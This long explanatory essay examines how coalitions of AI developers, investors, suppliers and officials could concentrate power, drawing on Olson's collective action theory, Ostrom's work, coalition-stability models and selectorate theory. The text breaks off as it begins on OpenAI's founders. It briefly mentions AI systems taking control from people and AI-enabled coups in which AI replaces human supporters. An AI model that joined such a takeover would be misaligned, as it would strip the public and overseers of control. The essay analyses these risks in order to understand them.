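# How groups of self-interested actors with shared technological aims concentrate power

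## What counts as concentrated power, and which groups are in question?

Power concentration is a shift of control over important decisions to fewer people, with weaker checks on them. It comes in degrees. A general who dissolves parliament concentrates far more power than a founder who acquires a majority of the votes in a large company. One kind of group that can cause such a shift is made up of people and organisations that all want the same technology built or adopted and each expect to gain from it. Engineers, investors, suppliers and heads of government may share such an aim but agree on little else.

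Such a group is a coalition, a set of actors who work together toward a common end while each keeps private interests. A coalition need not be secret or illegal. Many that form around a technology rely on ordinary contracts, share purchases and campaign donations, and their members may not intend to rule anyone. The concern is that, if the technology works, it may give members control over others far out of proportion to their numbers. Members also share a reason to oppose rules that would slow them down.

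Advanced artificial intelligence is the main case today. The strongest systems come from a handful of frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Few others can afford to compete. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, cost an estimated $480 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, researcher Rose Hadshar's survey of the problem for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

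### Power and its forms

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, taking power to be an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Resistance is the most important part of this definition. A company has shown power over its customers if they dislike its terms but have nowhere else to go, but not if they all happen to like its product.

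In discussions of AI, "power" can mean wealth, market share, political influence or control by force, and an actor can have one without another. Wealth is a claim on money and assets, and it brings control only where the owner also has a say in decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, describes a class of stock held primarily by strategic business partners. This stock carries the same economic rights as the ordinary shares but no votes, except where the law requires otherwise.

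A few companies have very large market shares, or portions of total sales, in AI hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, the hardware and processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI. A supplier with a large market share can decide whose orders to fill first, which matters a great deal to a developer short of chips. But it cannot pass laws, and a government can still forbid it to sell abroad.

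Political influence is sway over people who keep the formal right to decide, such as legislators, regulators and voters. Control by force is the ability to compel them. It may not require wealth or control of a market. For example, 80,000 Hours, drawing on scholarship on coups, reports that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

Each of these can be used to gain some of the others, though usually with some loss. A rich company can spend heavily on lobbying and still not get the law it wants. A market-share figure or a list of billionaires alone is therefore weak evidence of concentrated power. It is more useful to ask who makes a given decision and who could still block or reverse it.

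### What the members want

Self-interest here includes status, safety and the wish to see one's own values prevail, as well as money. An engineer who hopes to be remembered for building a machine smarter than any person has a reason to want it built, and so does a minister who fears that a rival state will build it first.

None of this requires bad faith. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in early talks in July 2026 about a stake for the US government, as political pressure on the company was rising. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that giving the public a financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI. He may well believe this even if the company would also benefit from having the government as a shareholder.

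A company's motives are harder to judge when its funding seems to conflict with its stated principles. Anthropic argued in a policy paper of May 2026 that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts that paper with the fact that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owns part of the company, and concludes that Anthropic is as calculating as its competitors. The facts do show a tension, but they are also consistent with sincerity, because people who truly think it vital that their own company stay ahead will find reasons to accept capital from almost anyone. The difference may matter less than it seems for the study of power, since a member who is certain of being the right person to hold a technology has as much reason to resist outside checks as one who only wants to get rich.

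### Four kinds of group

**Founders and executives of one company.** Anthropic's seven co-founders, through a company they own together, hold a single special share that carries no economic rights but has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. As a formal check on the founders, a trust of financially disinterested trustees elects a majority of the board. How much the trust limits them is open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust.

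**Companies tied by investment and supply.** The chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026. Google, which sells rival AI models, invested about $10 billion at the same time. Suppliers have even larger sums at stake. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing. These companies have opposed interests on price, and Google competes with Anthropic for customers, but they all gain if demand for AI keeps growing.

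**Industry political alliances.** Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports light regulation under a single set of national rules. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two sides spending millions against each other in a single New York primary.

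**Officials allied with a company.** MGX is a technology investment firm that Abu Dhabi set up with Mubadala, one of the emirate's state funds, as a founding partner. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, whom Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026) identifies as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. His responsibilities include national security, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026). MGX co-led a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI, and Abu Dhabi has given OpenAI public business. In November 2026 the company signed four agreements there, which range from government permits to Mubadala's investments, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026).

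These kinds overlap. Varghese (2026) notes in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX has also bought into Anthropic and xAI, so it is a state ally of one developer and an investor in three that compete. An owner with stakes in all three has more reason to care whether the sector is allowed to grow than which developer wins. These ties are ordinary, and most are on public record. A coalition could form from them, but none is evidence of a plan to seize power.

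### Alignment and the intelligence explosion

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Much of the discussion of AI risk concerns failures of alignment, which could end with AI systems taking control from people. Successful alignment still leaves open whose goals the system pursues. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by the humans who control an AI far smarter than people as a danger separate from takeover by AI. Reducing the risk of AI takeover can also increase the risk of human takeover. 80,000 Hours points out that someone who wants to seize power may hesitate to rely on AI systems that might turn on their owner, and good alignment would remove that deterrent.

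An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Each improved system is better at making the next, and the only people involved may be those who direct the research. In early 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the computation used in notable frontier training runs was growing by a factor of around 4.5 a year. Better algorithms were also cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, these increase what the paper calls effective training compute more than tenfold a year. Improvements made after the main training run, which Anthropic informally estimated at another threefold, bring the total to more than thirtyfold. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI does a large part of the research, total research effort should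 grow at closer to the AI rate, and the paper argues that a century of technological progress could follow within a decade.

The inputs are rough estimates. The 90% confidence interval for growth in training computation alone runs from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year for 2022 to 2024. Slow physical experiments would also hold back some fields, however many clever researchers there were. The loop has still become a commercial objective. Mowshowitz considers "closing the loop" Anthropic's core business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

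In an ordinary industry, a competitor six months behind can usually catch up. If each advance speeds up the next, a six-month lead might become permanent and concentrate power in the leader's hands, although the process could also stall early and let followers catch up.

### Today's baseline and three routes away from it

Power is already unequal. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours, and over 800 million live on less than $3 a day. But power is still spread out in that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue in Hadshar's figures, took in $680 billion, about 0.6% of the world GDP of $110 trillion.

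The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output, and slightly more on some estimates. Comparing Walmart's revenue with world GDP overstates the company's share, because revenue includes what Walmart pays its suppliers while GDP counts only value added. Its true share of world output is a good deal smaller. The broad point still holds, and the Walmart correction if anything strengthens it. A company would have to be far more powerful than any that exists now to make the important decisions for the world.

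Hadshar describes three routes by which it, or a government, or a faction within either, might do so:

- **Power grabs**, in which actors use AI to seize control of existing institutions. The starkest version is an AI-enabled coup, where AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters.
- **Economic forces**, which could make some actors so rich that they can sway institutions or go around them. If AI companies came to provide most of a state's revenue, its government would have less reason to look after citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needed.
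- **Epistemic interference**, an erosion of people's ability to understand events and to coordinate in their own interests. Some of this could be deliberate, as with secrecy or personalised lobbying. Some could come about by accident, for example if people relied on AI advisers with a slight bias towards the companies that built them.

The third route is the least studied, and Hadshar doubts that it could produce extreme concentration without help. It matters because it can weaken resistance to the others. Almost everyone, including most powerful people, stands to lose if a handful of rivals take control, so they would probably band together to stop it if they could see it happening. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar named the greatest worry as a combination of routes, in which wealth buys influence over information and the resulting confusion makes it easier to seize an institution.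 The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which route matters most. None may get far if competition keeps good AI cheap and widely available, or if legislatures and courts respond in time.

### Two definitions of the extreme case

Hadshar calls concentration extreme when a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. No institution meets this standard today, and even a successful coup in the most powerful country would be only a step towards it. The definition also requires that people hold the power. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without anyone planning to seize power. Its extreme form falls outside Hadshar's definition because it could end with no human in charge of anything.

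Stead and Hobbs set three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Entrenchment might happen because a ruler with loyal AI systems no longer needs the officers and officials who could once have removed him, or because a society comes to depend on systems it cannot replace.

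Each definition covers some cases that the other misses. Stead and Hobbs would count a group that dominates most of the world's population through military or economic means but leaves some important decisions to others, while Hadshar's definition excludes it. Hadshar treats permanence as a likely result of extreme concentration rather than part of its definition, so a world directorate that fell after five years would qualify. It would not meet Stead and Hobbs's three conditions, however much harm it did, and observers could hardly tell at the outset whether it would last. Stead and Hobbs also leave out power that its holders have not used. A benevolent clique that could overrule everyone but had so far chosen not to would satisfy Hadshar's definition if it made the decisions that mattered, but it is doubtful whether it would meet Stead and Hobbs's second condition.

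Neither definition specifies how many people make up a small group. A forecast needs a number, and one threshold in use is fewer than 25 people. Both definitions also leave out less extreme cases, such as a company that comes to dictate terms to its own regulator. Hadshar does recognise these cases, and suggests in the interview that if AI stopped improving, the concern would be moderate concentration of a kind seen before in history. The broader definition, a shift of control to fewer people with weaker checks on them, covers both moderate and extreme concentration.

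Both make a larger omission by treating the small group as a single actor with a single will. A coalition of founders, suppliers, donors and officials is made up of separate actors, who have to find one another, divide the costs and trust each other with the proceeds before they can take control of anything.

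## Why can a small group organise when the public cannot?

Before the members of a coalition can benefit from a law, somebody has to spend money and time lobbying for it. Once the law passes, it helps every firm in the industry, including those that contributed nothing, so each firm would gain most by leaving the work to others. If they all do so, the law never passes and they all lose. This collective action problem is far worse for a nation of consumers than for an industry of five firms.

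In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interest often keeps people from working together to further a common interest, contrary to what many social scientists then assumed. People compare what they would give up by acting with what they themselves would gain, and in a large group nearly all of the gain goes to others.

### When one member will pay for everyone

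A collective good is a benefit that nobody can practically withhold from the rest of a group once one member has obtained it. Tariffs and lenient safety rules are examples. Let V be the value of such a good to the whole group, C the cost of obtaining it, and F the fraction of V that goes to one member. That member gains F × V. If F × V is greater than C, the member would rather pay the whole cost alone than go without.

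Suppose a proposed rule would be worth $10 billion to five technology firms, or $2 billion each. It would cost the 300 million people of their country $40 each, or $12 billion in all. A campaign for or against the rule would cost $100 million, and an unopposed campaign would win.

| | One firm | One citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning to the whole group (V) | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| Member's fraction (F) | 1/5 | 1/300,000,000 |
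| Member's own stake (F × V) | $2 billion | $40 |
| Cost of a campaign (C) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Would pay for it alone? | Yes | No |

Any of the five firms that spent $100 million on the campaign would gain twenty times that amount if the rule passed, so it would break even with only a one-in-twenty chance of success. No citizen would spend $100 million opposing the rule to save $40, so it passes and leaves the country $2 billion worse off, before counting the cost of the campaign.

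Each citizen has little financial reason to help pay for a campaign, even if all of them would benefit from it. If every citizen gave about 33 cents, they could fund a campaign with a good chance of saving them $40 each. But a citizen who gives nothing still saves the $40 if the others' campaign succeeds. If each dollar raises the chance of success by one in 100 million, a citizen's dollar brings that citizen $0.0000004 in expected savings, while a firm's dollar brings the firm $20.

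The same arithmetic means that even a small group tends to get less of a shared good than would be best for it. When firms can buy more or less of the good, such as a wider or narrower exemption, each firm spends until its last dollar returns just a dollar to itself. A firm that gets a fifth of the gain therefore stops when its last dollar brings the industry $5, even though more spending would still profit the industry. The member with the largest stake pays most of the cost. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it could help explain why large countries bore a disproportionate share of NATO's burdens.

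### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain even if it paid the whole cost alone. The five firms form such a group. They could still fail if each waited for another to pay, though Olson doubted that they would all keep making that mistake.

In an intermediate group, nobody gains enough to pay alone, but the members are few enough to notice who is contributing. The five firms would be such a group if the campaign cost $3 billion. Two of them could split the bill and each come out $500 million ahead, but each would rather two others paid. The theory gives no definite answer on whether they would reach an agreement.

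A latent group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member, so nobody notices or reacts to a free rider. Organising a larger group also takes more work and money, since someone has to find the members, bargain over their shares and staff an office before the group obtains anything. Olson concluded that a latent group will not act unless its members have some incentive other than the common good. His examples included consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers.

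American lobbying seemed to support Olson's theory. In a congressional index of lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. But this pattern could also appear if businesses had more money to spend on lobbying.

### Selective incentives

Some large groups do organise. Olson explained most of them by selective incentives, which reward only the people who contribute to a group's effort or penalise only those who don't. Doctors who joined the American Medical Association and its local societies got technical journals, conferences and help against malpractice suits. Their dues also paid for a powerful lobby, but few would have joined for the lobbying alone. Trade unions relied more on compulsion, through agreements that employers would hire only union members.

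The American Farm Bureau Federation is closer to a test case. It grew out of county associations that many states required before they would fund a county agent to teach farmers better methods. Members got priority for the agent's help. By 1921 the federation had 466,000 members. Critics then objected to public money supporting a lobby, and a new agreement restricted the agents' work for members. Membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, even as the federation won more of the laws farmers wanted. Hard times on the farm may explain part of the fall, but farmers did not join in proportion to what the lobby achieved for them.

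Friendship and reputation can motivate people to contribute to a group, just as money can. People who know each other can shun a member who fails to contribute and honour one who does. A small group can use these social incentives with little effort or expense. A large group can use them only if it is a federation of small ones, such as a national union with local branches.

### What a shared technological aim changes

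Coalitions that form around a technology can readily offer selective incentives in the form of equity, or part-ownership of a company. An engineer may receive shares only after working at the company for several years, and an investor only by putting in money. Someone who only hopes the technology will succeed receives no shares.

A rise in a company's share price is a collective good for its shareholders. Olson observed that small shareholders in a large corporation have little reason to challenge even corrupt managers, because almost all of the benefit would go to other shareholders. Equity therefore encourages political action most when a few people hold a lot of it. Suppose a favourable rule adds 1% to the value of a $1 trillion company. An employee with $200,000 in shares gains $2,000, while a fund that owns 5% of the company gains $500 million, enough to justify paying for a $100 million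 campaign alone.

Agreement is also easier for a group that has already organised for some other purpose, because it has done much of the work needed to act together. Founders, investors and suppliers sit on the same boards and negotiate long contracts, and many have worked together before. They can use ordinary business dealings to learn who supports a campaign and to put pressure on anyone who does not.

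One member's success can benefit the others. Broadcom is both a supplier to Anthropic and a shareholder in it, so it can gain in two ways if Anthropic grows. An investor with stakes in several rivals, such as MGX, can gain from a campaign that any one of them pays for. An investor that owned a tenth of each of the five firms in the invented case would gain $1 billion from the rule, enough to justify paying for the campaign alone.

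Olson also made a partial exception for movements with utopian aims. If someone expects an almost infinite benefit, even a tiny increase in its likelihood can justify contributing. Some people who want advanced AI have hopes on that scale. Other people fear that it will kill everyone, and the same reasoning would give them grounds to make large sacrifices to stop it.

### Rivalry over who builds it first

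Technology companies share some interests and compete over others. Olson called a group inclusive when one member's benefit takes little or nothing from the rest, and exclusive when members compete for a fixed amount. Companies seeking a tax cut are an inclusive group and welcome every ally, but when they compete for customers they are an exclusive group and want fewer rivals.

AI developers can all gain from light regulation, but they cannot all be first to build a given system. If an early lead became permanent, as it might in an intelligence explosion, the other developers could lose almost everything. If the invented rule instead gave one firm $14 billion and took $1 billion from each of the other four, the industry would still gain $10 billion in total, but each of the four would pay $100 million to defeat the rule. The public would then have a well-funded ally without spending anything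 itself. Rival AI companies and investors already back opposing super PACs. Such help is unreliable because the four losing firms would support a different rule that harmed the public just as much but shared the gains among all five.

Rivals find it much harder to cooperate on a project that needs all of them than on one that needs only some. If firms agree to restrict output to raise prices, even one firm that stays out can expand and take much of the benefit. Each firm can therefore demand generous terms for joining, and the agreement may collapse. A voluntary agreement among AI developers to slow down would be similarly difficult because any developer that refused could overtake the rest. A campaign against regulation needs only enough contributors to pay for it, so rivals may find it easier to resist limits together than to agree to them.

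### When larger groups do better

Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, disputed the idea that size itself stops large groups from organising. They argued that the idea holds when the cost of a good rises in proportion to the number of people who share it. But many political goods have jointness of supply, which means they cost the same however many people benefit. Lobbying for a tax loophole, for example, may cost no more when it helps a thousand companies than when it helps one. A larger group then has an advantage because it is more likely to include someone willing and able to pay.

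Suppose one computer user in a hundred would pay for a network connection that everyone at the same site could use. A site with 10 users has about a 10% chance of having at least one such person. With 100 users the chance is about 63%, and with 1,000 it is nearly 100%.

The number of contributors needed can fall as the group grows. Oliver and Marwell imagined users who wanted to buy a $125 software package and would give $5 each on average. If everyone gave the same amount, it would take 25 contributors, whatever the size of the group. If a few people were willing to give far more than the average, it would take 15 contributors in a group of 100, nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group of 10,000. The larger groups need fewer contributors because they have more unusually generous members. These members are the group's critical mass, the few who give enough to make action possible.

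If one in a million of the 300 million citizens would give $1 million to defeat the rule, there would be about 300 such donors, and any 100 of them could fund the campaign. A country of 3 million people would have about three. Nobody would give $1 million to save $40, so the donors would need another motive, such as principle or fear. Oliver and Marwell allow for any motive, whereas Olson avoided explaining political action by moral motives, which are hard to verify.

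In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) distinguished cases in which a few people provide the good for everyone from cases in which they supply the money and work needed to start, which draws many others in. The first is most likely when each further contribution achieves less than the one before. A mass movement resembles the second, because an office, a mailing list and a date for a march make it much easier for the next person to take part.

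Relying on large contributors has limits. They have to find each other, though Oliver and Marwell point out that very wealthy people mostly know one another already. They also accept that people with equally small stakes, acting in isolation, will generally do nothing. They argue that the rich get their way "not because there are few of them, but because they are wealthy". A public cause that depends on a few rich backers may come to reflect what those backers want. Anthropic, which backs the super PAC network Public First, has a commercial interest in how the law treats its rivals.

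### What people do in practice

Experiments have found far more cooperation than pure self-interest would produce. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000) reviewed games in which players decide how much of their money to put into a common fund. In a typical ten-player version, when someone contributes ten units, every player, including the contributor, receives five. The group receives 50 units in total, but the contributor loses five overall, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. Real players gave between 40% and 60% of their money in one-round games and in the first round of longer games.

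Contributions then tended to fall, and over 70% of players gave nothing in a final round announced in advance. When players could talk face to face, cooperation rose sharply and lasted to the end, even though nobody could enforce their promises. Many also spent their own money to punish those who gave less than the average. Ostrom inferred that some people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as enough others do, and that some will bear a cost to punish free riders. In later experiments, described in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, groups of up to 100 people provided a public good much as small groups did, even when one person's contribution had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that cooperation need not collapse as groups grow, though experiments with 100 volunteers may not show how 300 million strangers would behave.

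Villagers and fishers in many countries have managed shared forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without relying on the state to enforce the rules. Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted had clear boundaries, so people knew whom they were cooperating with, and rules suited to local conditions. Most of those affected could help change the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties depended on the seriousness of the offence. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and found these principles well supported.

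The monitors and penalties partly vindicate Olson. In every long-lived system of this kind that Ostrom knew of, people spent resources on watching each other and punishing violations, because they were still tempted to free ride. People started cooperating because they trusted each other, and selective penalties helped to keep them cooperating.

Smaller groups do not always organise better. *Analyzing Collective Action* (Ostrom, 2009) cites research on community forests in India in which medium-sized groups did best. Very small groups lacked resources, and very large ones had more conflict and found it harder to coordinate. The paper also notes that gangs and cartels are forms of collective action. The conditions that help villagers protect a forest, such as regular meetings and knowledge of each other's past behaviour, can also help five firms weaken a rule. Most citizens have no such contact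 with the other people the rule affects.

### Large publics that organised

Mass movements are the hardest cases for a simple reading of Olson, in which size alone prevents action. Women and Black Americans built much larger movements in the United States than many smaller groups did. Oliver and Marwell cite a 1969 study of American campuses by Scott and El-Assal, in which the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of demonstrations and other disturbances, with more of them on larger campuses.

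None of these movements mobilised everyone who stood to gain, and a small number of very active people did most of the work. Ostrom reviewed research on the civil rights movement, which found that organisers looked for ways to assure potential participants that many others would also take part, as conditional cooperators need to know this. Churches also helped, since their members already knew each other and could commit to a protest together. Like a federation, they let a large movement use the social pressures of small groups.

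Citizens also have votes, which the invented case leaves out. Olson suggested that many people who would not give time or money to a cause will still vote for it, because voting takes too little effort for them to notice. A legislator who expects voters to punish support for the rule may oppose it even if nobody campaigns against it. But voters have to know about the rule and care about it more than the many other issues that affect their vote.

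Olson's inequality still explains who has a financial reason to act alone, but larger groups are not always less able to act. Five firms have an advantage over 300 million citizens because each firm has billions at stake and can easily reach the other four. The public can overcome much of that advantage if it has some committed donors, existing organisations and a way to show people that others will join. However, someone has to put these in place, often after the firms have begun to lobby.

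The firms' advantage is greatest on narrow questions. Olson thought that individual industries had disproportionate power over their own tariffs and tax rules, but that business as a whole did not have disproportionate power. The National Association of Manufacturers, which got about half of its money from 5% of its members, failed to block measures it opposed, and business in general failed to stop the growth of social welfare laws and progressive taxation. On those broader questions, business faced unions and other large organisations that already had members and money. A technical exemption for AI developers might meet no organised opposition, while unions would probably oppose a law that threatened millions of jobs.

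## What holds such a group together, and when does it split?

A group that has won something must then divide it. Business partners can ask a court to enforce their contract, but a group that controls a state, or a technology that puts it beyond the reach of courts, has nobody above it to enforce its bargains. Any member who promises to share control can break the promise once they are strong enough, and the others know this from the start.

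### A coalition without binding promises

In *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (2007; final version 2008), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin worked out which group would end up ruling under these conditions. In their model, each person has a fixed amount of power, which might come from soldiers, money or followers, and everyone knows how much everyone else has. In the simplest version, any group with more than half the total power can expel the rest, who then get nothing and have no further say. Those who remain can then expel each other in the same way. When the expulsions stop, the remaining members divide the resources in proportion to their power.

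A winning coalition is a group with enough power to prevail over everyone else, which here means more than half of the total power. Where one person heads the regime, it consists of the supporters that ruler must keep to stay in power. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup can expel the rest and then remain stable itself.

Applying the second definition to the smallest groups first avoids circularity. One person alone is stable, because there is nobody left to expel. A pair is unstable unless the two have exactly equal power, because the stronger has more than half and can expel the weaker. Three people with unequal powers are stable as long as none of them has more than half of their combined power, because any two who expelled the third would form an unstable pair. A group of four is stable if no single member or trio both has a majority of the power and would be stable alone. Larger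 groups are tested the same way.

Among coalitions that are both winning and self-enforcing, the one with the least total power rules. Members prefer it because a person with power p in a coalition with total power T receives the fraction p/T, which is larger when the other members have less power.

### Three members, then four

Suppose A has power 3, B has 4 and C has 5. The total is 12, so a winning coalition needs more than 6. Nobody has that much alone, but any two do together. A and B could expel C, for example, and A's share would rise from 3/12 to 3/7. B would then have 4 of the remaining 7 and could expel A. Knowing this, A refuses to join the plot. The weaker partner in each of the other pairs has the same reason to refuse, so all three stay.

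A group's members need not like or trust each other for it to hold together. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) argue in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, an earlier version of the work, that a coalition holds together because the smaller winning coalitions inside it would fall apart. They infer that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

Now add D, who has power 10. The total rises to 22, and a winning coalition needs more than 11.

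| Coalition | Total power | Winning? | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| D alone | 10 | No | – |
| Any two of A, B and C | 7 to 9 | No | – |
| A, B and C | 12 | Yes | Nothing: the three are stable |
| D and any one other | 13 to 15 | Yes | D expels the other |
| D and any two others | 17 to 19 | Yes | D expels both |
| All four | 22 | Yes | A, B and C expel D |

A, B and C rule without D, the strongest of the four. D lacks the power to rule alone, and none of the others will accept such a strong partner.

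D would do better with less power. If D could permanently reduce its power from 10 to 4.5, the weakest stable winning coalition would be A, B and D, with 11.5 of the total 16.5, and C would be excluded instead of D. A powerful actor may therefore gain by giving up soldiers, shares or votes, but only if the others believe the loss is permanent.

A stricter voting rule does not always protect the weak, either. If expelling someone took more than two-thirds of the power instead of half, B and C would expel A, since together they have 9 of the original 12. The two could then form a lasting pair, because C's 5 of the remaining 9 would not be enough to expel B. B would no longer have to fear being expelled next, and that fear was what had protected A.

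### When one member suddenly gains

In the earlier example with only A, B and C, suppose C's power grows from 5 to 8. C then has 8 of the total 15, which is more than A and B have together, so it rules alone.

The gain might come from a new weapon or, most relevant here, from an AI system far better than anyone else's. The AI example is only an illustration and does not come from Acemoglu and colleagues, but it shows how abrupt the change can be. C still needs a partner with power 6.9 but can rule alone with 7.1, so a gain of just over 40% turns one of three roughly equal actors into a sole ruler.

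General progress would not have this effect. If all three members doubled their power, the same coalition would rule, because only their relative power matters. A group of AI developers, investors and officials could therefore stay together through years of rapid advances that strengthened all of them in proportion, but break up after a smaller advance that strengthened only one member.

The coalition could split before a breakthrough happens if its members expect one. The model holds power fixed, but suppose that A and B can see C's gain coming. B then has a strong reason to move against C while A and B together still outweigh C. A would normally refuse to join, for fear of B, but A will lose everything anyway and so has little left to protect.

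D's presence would change the outcome again. With powers of 3, 4, 8 and 10, C cannot rule alone, and the weakest stable winning coalition is A, C and D. B is left out, but C and D restrain each other and A survives. Members who help remove a strong rival may therefore be removing the only person who could later restrain one of their partners.

### Do juntas end in personal rule?

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that juntas, small groups that rule jointly, tend to give way to rule by one person because the members compete for power and expel each other until one remains. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin later tested this idea in a game with no fixed end and found that a junta need not end this way, though it does if its members are short-sighted enough.

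The example of A, B and C shows why patience matters. Suppose the members divide resources once a year. If A stays loyal, A receives 25% every year. If A helps B expel C, A receives about 43% for one year and then nothing. A should refuse if A values a payment next year at more than about 42% of the same payment today. Someone who badly needs money now, or who doubts that the group will last another year, may help B.

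The same economists compared juntas with democracies, where people who lose a vote keep the right to take part in the next one. In a democracy, A can safely join B against C, because C will still be there as a possible ally if B turns on A. A and B govern with 7 out of 12, the smallest possible majority. Without that right, A needs C to stay in the ruling group as protection against B. A ruling coalition in a nondemocracy therefore never has less total power than it would in a democracy with the same members, and may have more. It is not necessarily kinder to outsiders, since anyone it expels loses everything.

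The record of actual regimes is mixed. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Insiders have been more dangerous to rulers than popular uprisings have. But they also describe many regimes in which several factions share power because none can defeat the others, which is closer to the stable trio than to Tullock's prediction.

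### Why supporters stay with a leader

A, B and C are rivals of roughly equal standing. Many groups instead have a leader and a much larger body of followers, whom the leader must pay or persuade. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, describes such groups using selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some formal or practical say in who leads. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs.

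The size of the winning coalition affects what the leader spends money on. Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend and needs 100 supporters. The ruler could give each of them $1 million in cash, and no public service is likely to be worth that much to any of them. If the ruler needs 5 million supporters, the same money comes to $20 each, and they would prefer a clean water system that costs $100 million and is worth $100 to every resident. Leaders with small winning coalitions therefore tend to hand out private rewards, and leaders with large ones tend to provide public goods, even when the leaders don't differ in character.

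Loyalty depends on how easily the leader could replace a supporter. A challenger who seizes power will also need a winning coalition, but may not keep the people who helped. If 100 supporters are enough and 10,000 people could fill those places, someone who changes sides has only about a one-in-100 chance of a lasting place in the new regime. If a leader needs 5,001 of the 10,000, the chance is slightly better than even, and changing sides is much less risky. Leaders therefore prefer to need few supporters and to have many possible replacements. AI that could do the supporters' work would further reduce the number a leader needs and make those who remain easier to replace.

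Supporters need some assurance that a leader will keep promises after winning. The economist Roger Myerson argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) that a leader who answers to nobody can recruit only limited support, because followers expect to be cheated. The leader can recruit more supporters by bringing them together in a court or council, where they can compare how they are treated and jointly bring down a leader who cheats any one of them. An ambitious leader may accept such limits out of self-interest, but that incentive disappears if the leader no longer needs followers.

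### What the models leave out

In the Acemoglu–Egorov–Sonin model, everyone knows exactly how much power everyone else has, but members of real groups often find out only when they fight. Power also comes in forms that are hard to add together. A director has a vote, an engineer has knowledge and an investor has money, and which of these counts most may depend on the dispute.

The model includes neither laws that restrain members nor friendship between them. A court order or a sense of obligation can keep a majority from expelling someone even when the majority would gain from it, and anger or pride can lead people to break up a group that benefits them. Egorov and Sonin leave emotion, religion and culture out of their survey of nondemocratic politics but caution that these may matter. They regard formal models as tools for studying institutions and social relations, not as descriptions of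 any real regime.

In business, moreover, expelled members may keep their shares, and they can found a competitor. OpenAI's history includes several examples, and its founders left unusually detailed records of what they feared from each other. The company has published some of these records to defend itself in court, so the selection is partial, but the emails were written during the dispute by people who did not expect strangers to read them.

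### OpenAI's founders and the "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders began with a common rival, Google. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that year with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. Musk gave it $38 million in its first years.

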